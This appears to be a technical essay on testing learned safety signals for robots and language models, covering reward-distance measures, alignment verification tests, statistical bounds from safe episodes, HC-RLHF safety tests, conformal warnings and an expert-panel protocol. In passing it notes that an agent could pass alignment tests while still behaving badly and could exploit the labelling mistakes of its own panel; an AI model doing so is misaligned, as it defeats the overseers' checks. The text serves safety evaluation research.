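*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced an earlier measure, EPIC, and reports that it predicted the return of trained policies even in unseen environments. Skalse and colleagues compared EPIC and STARC on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the equivalent STARC distance.

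In larger environments the program must estimate the distance from samples, and noise inflates the result. For a simulated arm, two reward functions that should have had a distance of 0 had an estimated distance of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. The functions were ranked in the right order, but the numbers were hard to interpret on their own. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a scale from 0 to 1 and notes that almost all pairs of reward functions have a distance close to 0.5, so a reward function at a distance of 0.4 is little better than a random guess.

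These distances ignore a cost function's scale, which matters in constrained reinforcement learning. Halving a cost function doesn't change how it ranks policies, so the distance between the original and the halved version is zero. But a limit of 20 on the halved cost permits a true cost of 40. Anyone who uses these distances for a cost function with a threshold has to check its scale separately.

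They also require a true function to compare with. Without one, a designer can still measure the distance between two signals learned from different panels. A large distance would show that at least one of the signals is wrong.

### A driving test for agents

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the shortest set of questions that would reveal whether an agent shares a person's values, like a driving test. They count a robot as aligned within $\epsilon$ if its policy $\pi'$ satisfies

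$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi'}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

where both values use the person's reward function and $V^*$ is the best achievable. The tester chooses how often a misaligned robot may pass and an aligned one may fail.

Suppose a robot loses $w_t$ for every step and a further $w_s$ for every step beside the stairs. At one staircase it can take five steps, one of them beside the stairs, or nine steps, none of them beside the stairs. Experts want it to take the longer route, which it will do if $w_s$ is more than four times $w_t$. At another staircase, avoiding a single step beside the stairs adds twelve steps. Experts prefer the short route there, so $w_s$ should be less than twelve times $w_t$. If these are the only two choices in the building, checking which route the robot prefers at each staircase is a complete test.

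Brown and colleagues prove that such tests can establish exact alignment when the robot consistently maximises a weighted sum of features that it shares with the tester. A robot whose reward function also depends on something outside those features, such as loose cables, could pass the tests and still behave badly. A trained agent also may not consistently maximise its own reward function.

A designer can check a learned safety signal by testing it after every update on a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. Passing doesn't prove that the signal is right, but a failure shows exactly which question it gets wrong.

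### What 300 safe episodes can show

If a policy has a probability $p$ of a violation in each episode, and episodes are independent, it completes $n$ of them without a violation with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 300 episodes, this falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.00994$$

An engineer who sees no violations in 300 episodes can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 1%. A single violation would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%.

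The unit of evidence is the episode, because steps within an episode aren't independent. A robot may go 1,000 steps in a corridor without an accident only because the corridor was clear that day. For the same reason, 300 runs from one starting point with the furniture in one arrangement provide little evidence about other arrangements.

The bound also covers only the violations that someone notices. If experts detect 80% of them, a noticed rate below 1% means a true rate below 1.25%. If they can't see the cable at all, running more episodes won't help. The bound applies to the frequency of violations and doesn't limit their severity.

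The labels that RLSF collects during training can't support a bound of this kind. Its novelty rule shows experts a trajectory only if it contains enough states with new codes. A trained agent mostly repeats familiar routes, so the rule rarely selects the behaviour that matters most in use. Suppose the agent takes one familiar route in 95% of its episodes and has an accident in 2% of those episodes. The experts might see hundreds of novel trajectories without a violation even though the agent's overall accident rate is at least 1.9%.

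The uneven sampling cannot be corrected by the common method of giving more weight to cases that were unlikely to be selected, because a completely familiar trajectory has no chance of being selected. The codes make this worse because they can treat different states as the same. RLSF calculates each code from the signs of random weighted sums of the state's features, so multiplying all the features by three leaves the code unchanged. If the state consisted only of a robot's velocity, one metre per second and three metres per second in the same direction would count as the same state.

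Novelty is a sensible way to choose training questions. The designer just needs a separate random sample for the final test.

### Tests that can reject the trained model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) propose HC-RLHF, a method for language models. It is based on a bound on costs rather than a count of violations. The method splits the prompts into one set for training and another for a final safety test. If the trained model fails the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model.

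For $m$ test answers with an average cost of $\bar c$ and a standard deviation of $\hat\sigma$, the upper bound on the expected cost is

$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. The model passes if $U$ is at or below the threshold. Say the threshold is 0, the average cost is −0.3, the standard deviation is 2 and $\delta$ is 5%. With 400 answers, the bound is −0.14 and the model passes. With 100 answers it is +0.03 and the model fails, although its average is the same.

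The t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples but less so if a few answers have enormous costs. Hoeffding's inequality requires only limits on the cost of a single answer, but a model needs many more answers to pass. If costs range from −10 to 10, a model with an average cost of −0.3 would need about 6,700 answers.

During training, HC-RLHF applies a stricter version of the same bound so that the model reaches the test with some margin. The margin is larger than the t-test alone would require because training in effect tries many models on the same data, and one of them may look safe by chance.

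Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times with $\delta$ at 10% and never got an unsafe model. Applying the calculation for safe episodes to these 30 successes puts the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, which only just supports the claim. The runs also resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every model passed the safety test, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the test would reject a bad one.

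In another experiment they tried five thresholds, once each. HC-RLHF met all of them, while Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest, −9 and −12. (In the printed algorithm, the test compares the cost with 0 whatever the threshold is. It should subtract the threshold first.)

A bigger problem is that the guarantee applies only to the learned cost. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses. Comparisons don't determine where the safe range ends, so a threshold of 0 has no fixed meaning, and high confidence that the cost is below it doesn't imply that people would find the answers harmless. They also used GPT-4 to compare the two models' answers to 100 new prompts. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. This is evidence that HC-RLHF improves on Safe RLHF, but a comparison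 can't show that either model is safe.

The remedy is to run the same test on fresh expert labels instead of the learned costs, so that the guarantee is about expert judgement. The guarantee would still hold only if prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in the test, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. That is doubtful once people start looking for ways around the safeguards.

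The risk of accepting an unsafe model also grows with each attempt. An unsafe model has at most a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, but if developers train 14 unsafe models and check each on a new test set, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 51%. Reusing the same test set is worse, because the developers may start to choose models that suit it. "No Solution Found" is safe only by definition, so an operator who responds to it by going back to the original model has to check that model as well.

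### Setting a warning level from expert stops

In its basic form, conformal prediction turns any danger score into a warning with a known chance of missing a danger, even if the score is poorly calibrated. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* applies the method to robots, with people giving feedback only by ending a trajectory when it becomes unsafe.

Suppose experts have stopped a robot 99 times, and the program recorded a danger score at each stop. The designer sorts the scores and sets the warning level at the fifth lowest. If the next dangerous trajectory comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the chance that it falls below the warning level is at most 5%. A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 stops.

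The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. A useless score that is the same everywhere would produce a warning at every moment and never miss a danger, so the designer has to measure false alarms on safe trajectories. The guarantee also lapses when the agent changes its behaviour, which the warnings are meant to make it do. Chittepu and colleagues similarly caution that their method of setting $\lambda$ after training may perform worse if the prompts used to set it differ from those in use. In both cases the designer has to collect new data and recalculate.

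### Checks on the target distribution

A safety preference distribution needs its own checks because the agent tries to match the whole distribution. To test how stable it is, the designer can randomly divide the experts into two panels, build a target from each panel's answers and calculate the transport cost between the targets. In the corridor with the stairs, the two targets might be (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which gives a transport cost of 0.2. An agent that perfectly matches the first target then has a transport cost of 0.2 to the second, so there is little point in trying to reduce its transport cost to either target below that.

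The difference between random halves of the panel somewhat overstates the full panel's uncertainty. For an average of independent answers, that difference is typically about twice the full panel's error. The designer should also split the panel by role, for example nurses against maintenance staff, to see whether the target depends on who was asked.

Two panels can disagree about a hazard even when the transport distance between their targets is small. On a board with 225 squares, each safe square has a weight of about half a percent. If one panel gives a square with a live cable the full score and the other gives it zero, the two targets remain almost identical, so the designer should compare the panels' lowest-scoring states directly.

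A small change in the target can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose the target is $(q, 0, 1-q)$ for the robot that has to park in one of three cells, with the cable across the middle one. The transport cost is $4(1-q)$ for the left end, $4q$ for the right end and 1 for the middle. If $q$ is 0.24, the robot parks at the right end, where the cost is 0.96. If $q$ is 0.26, the cost there rises to 1.04 and the robot parks on the cable. Experts could easily differ by two percentage points. Developers can find such cases by retraining the agent on slightly different targets, such as those of the two panels, and comparing how often it enters the states that experts consider dangerous.

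Another check, which should be run in a simulator, is to train an agent with the safe and dangerous ends of the target reversed. If it behaves much like the original agent, the target had little influence and the task reward was keeping that agent safe. The original agent's good behaviour is then no evidence that the target was right.

Finally, the designer should find out how close any policy can get to the target, since the environment's rules may make an exact match impossible. In the corridor, a robot that always takes the same action in the same cell can't get its transport cost below 0.2. If its transport cost after training is 0.5, better training could reduce it by at most 0.3.

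### A protocol with human experts

These checks complement each other, but their order matters because some of them use up data that others need. A reasonable protocol for a robot would be:

1. Choose the pass marks before collecting any data, for example at most 1% of episodes with a violation. Set aside a test panel of experts who will give no training labels.
2. In a simulator with a known cost function, train one agent on a script's answers, one on people's answers to the same questions and one on the true costs. The difference between the first two shows how much human mistakes matter.
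3. Have two training panels label the same random clips separately, with some clips repeated in a later session. Measure how well the panels agree, then test the signal on held-out trajectories for missed dangers, false alarms and calibration.
4. Learn a separate signal from each panel and train an agent on each. Let each panel judge the agent trained on the other's answers, since an agent is most likely to have exploited the mistakes of its own panel.
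5. If the signal is a safety preference distribution, check its stability, the policy's sensitivity to it and whether any policy can reach it.
6. Freeze the final signal and policy. Run 300 new episodes with varied starting points and surroundings, and have the test panel judge them.
7. If the agent fails, correct it and repeat the final test with new episodes and half the permitted risk of error each time. The risk then goes from 5% to 2.5% and 1.25%, and the total stays below 10% however many attempts there are.

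The test panel shouldn't know which agent it is watching. The designer should also mix in recordings with known violations to measure how many the panel notices. If it catches 48 out of 60, its detection rate is about 80%, and the bound on the agent's violations has to be raised to account for those the panel misses. Some of the known violations should be hard to spot, or the measured detection rate will be too high.

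The final test takes a manageable amount of expert time. If an episode lasts 100 seconds, one expert can watch 300 of them in a little over eight hours, so a panel of three needs about 25 hours in total. A person would have needed months to provide the labels that RLSF's script supplied for Point Goal. Agents that fail will take more expert time, because each new attempt needs more episodes.

On a physical robot, the 300 episodes should be run only after the agent has passed in a simulator, with someone standing by to stop it. Each stop should count as a violation, even if the robot might have turned away in time. This makes the test somewhat too strict, but letting the robot continue would risk an accident. The protocol still can't show that a disaster is rare enough when the acceptable rate is very low. For a rate of one in a million, the same calculation gives about three million episodes,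 which is too many to run on a robot, so the designer will need a physical barrier at the top of the stairs.
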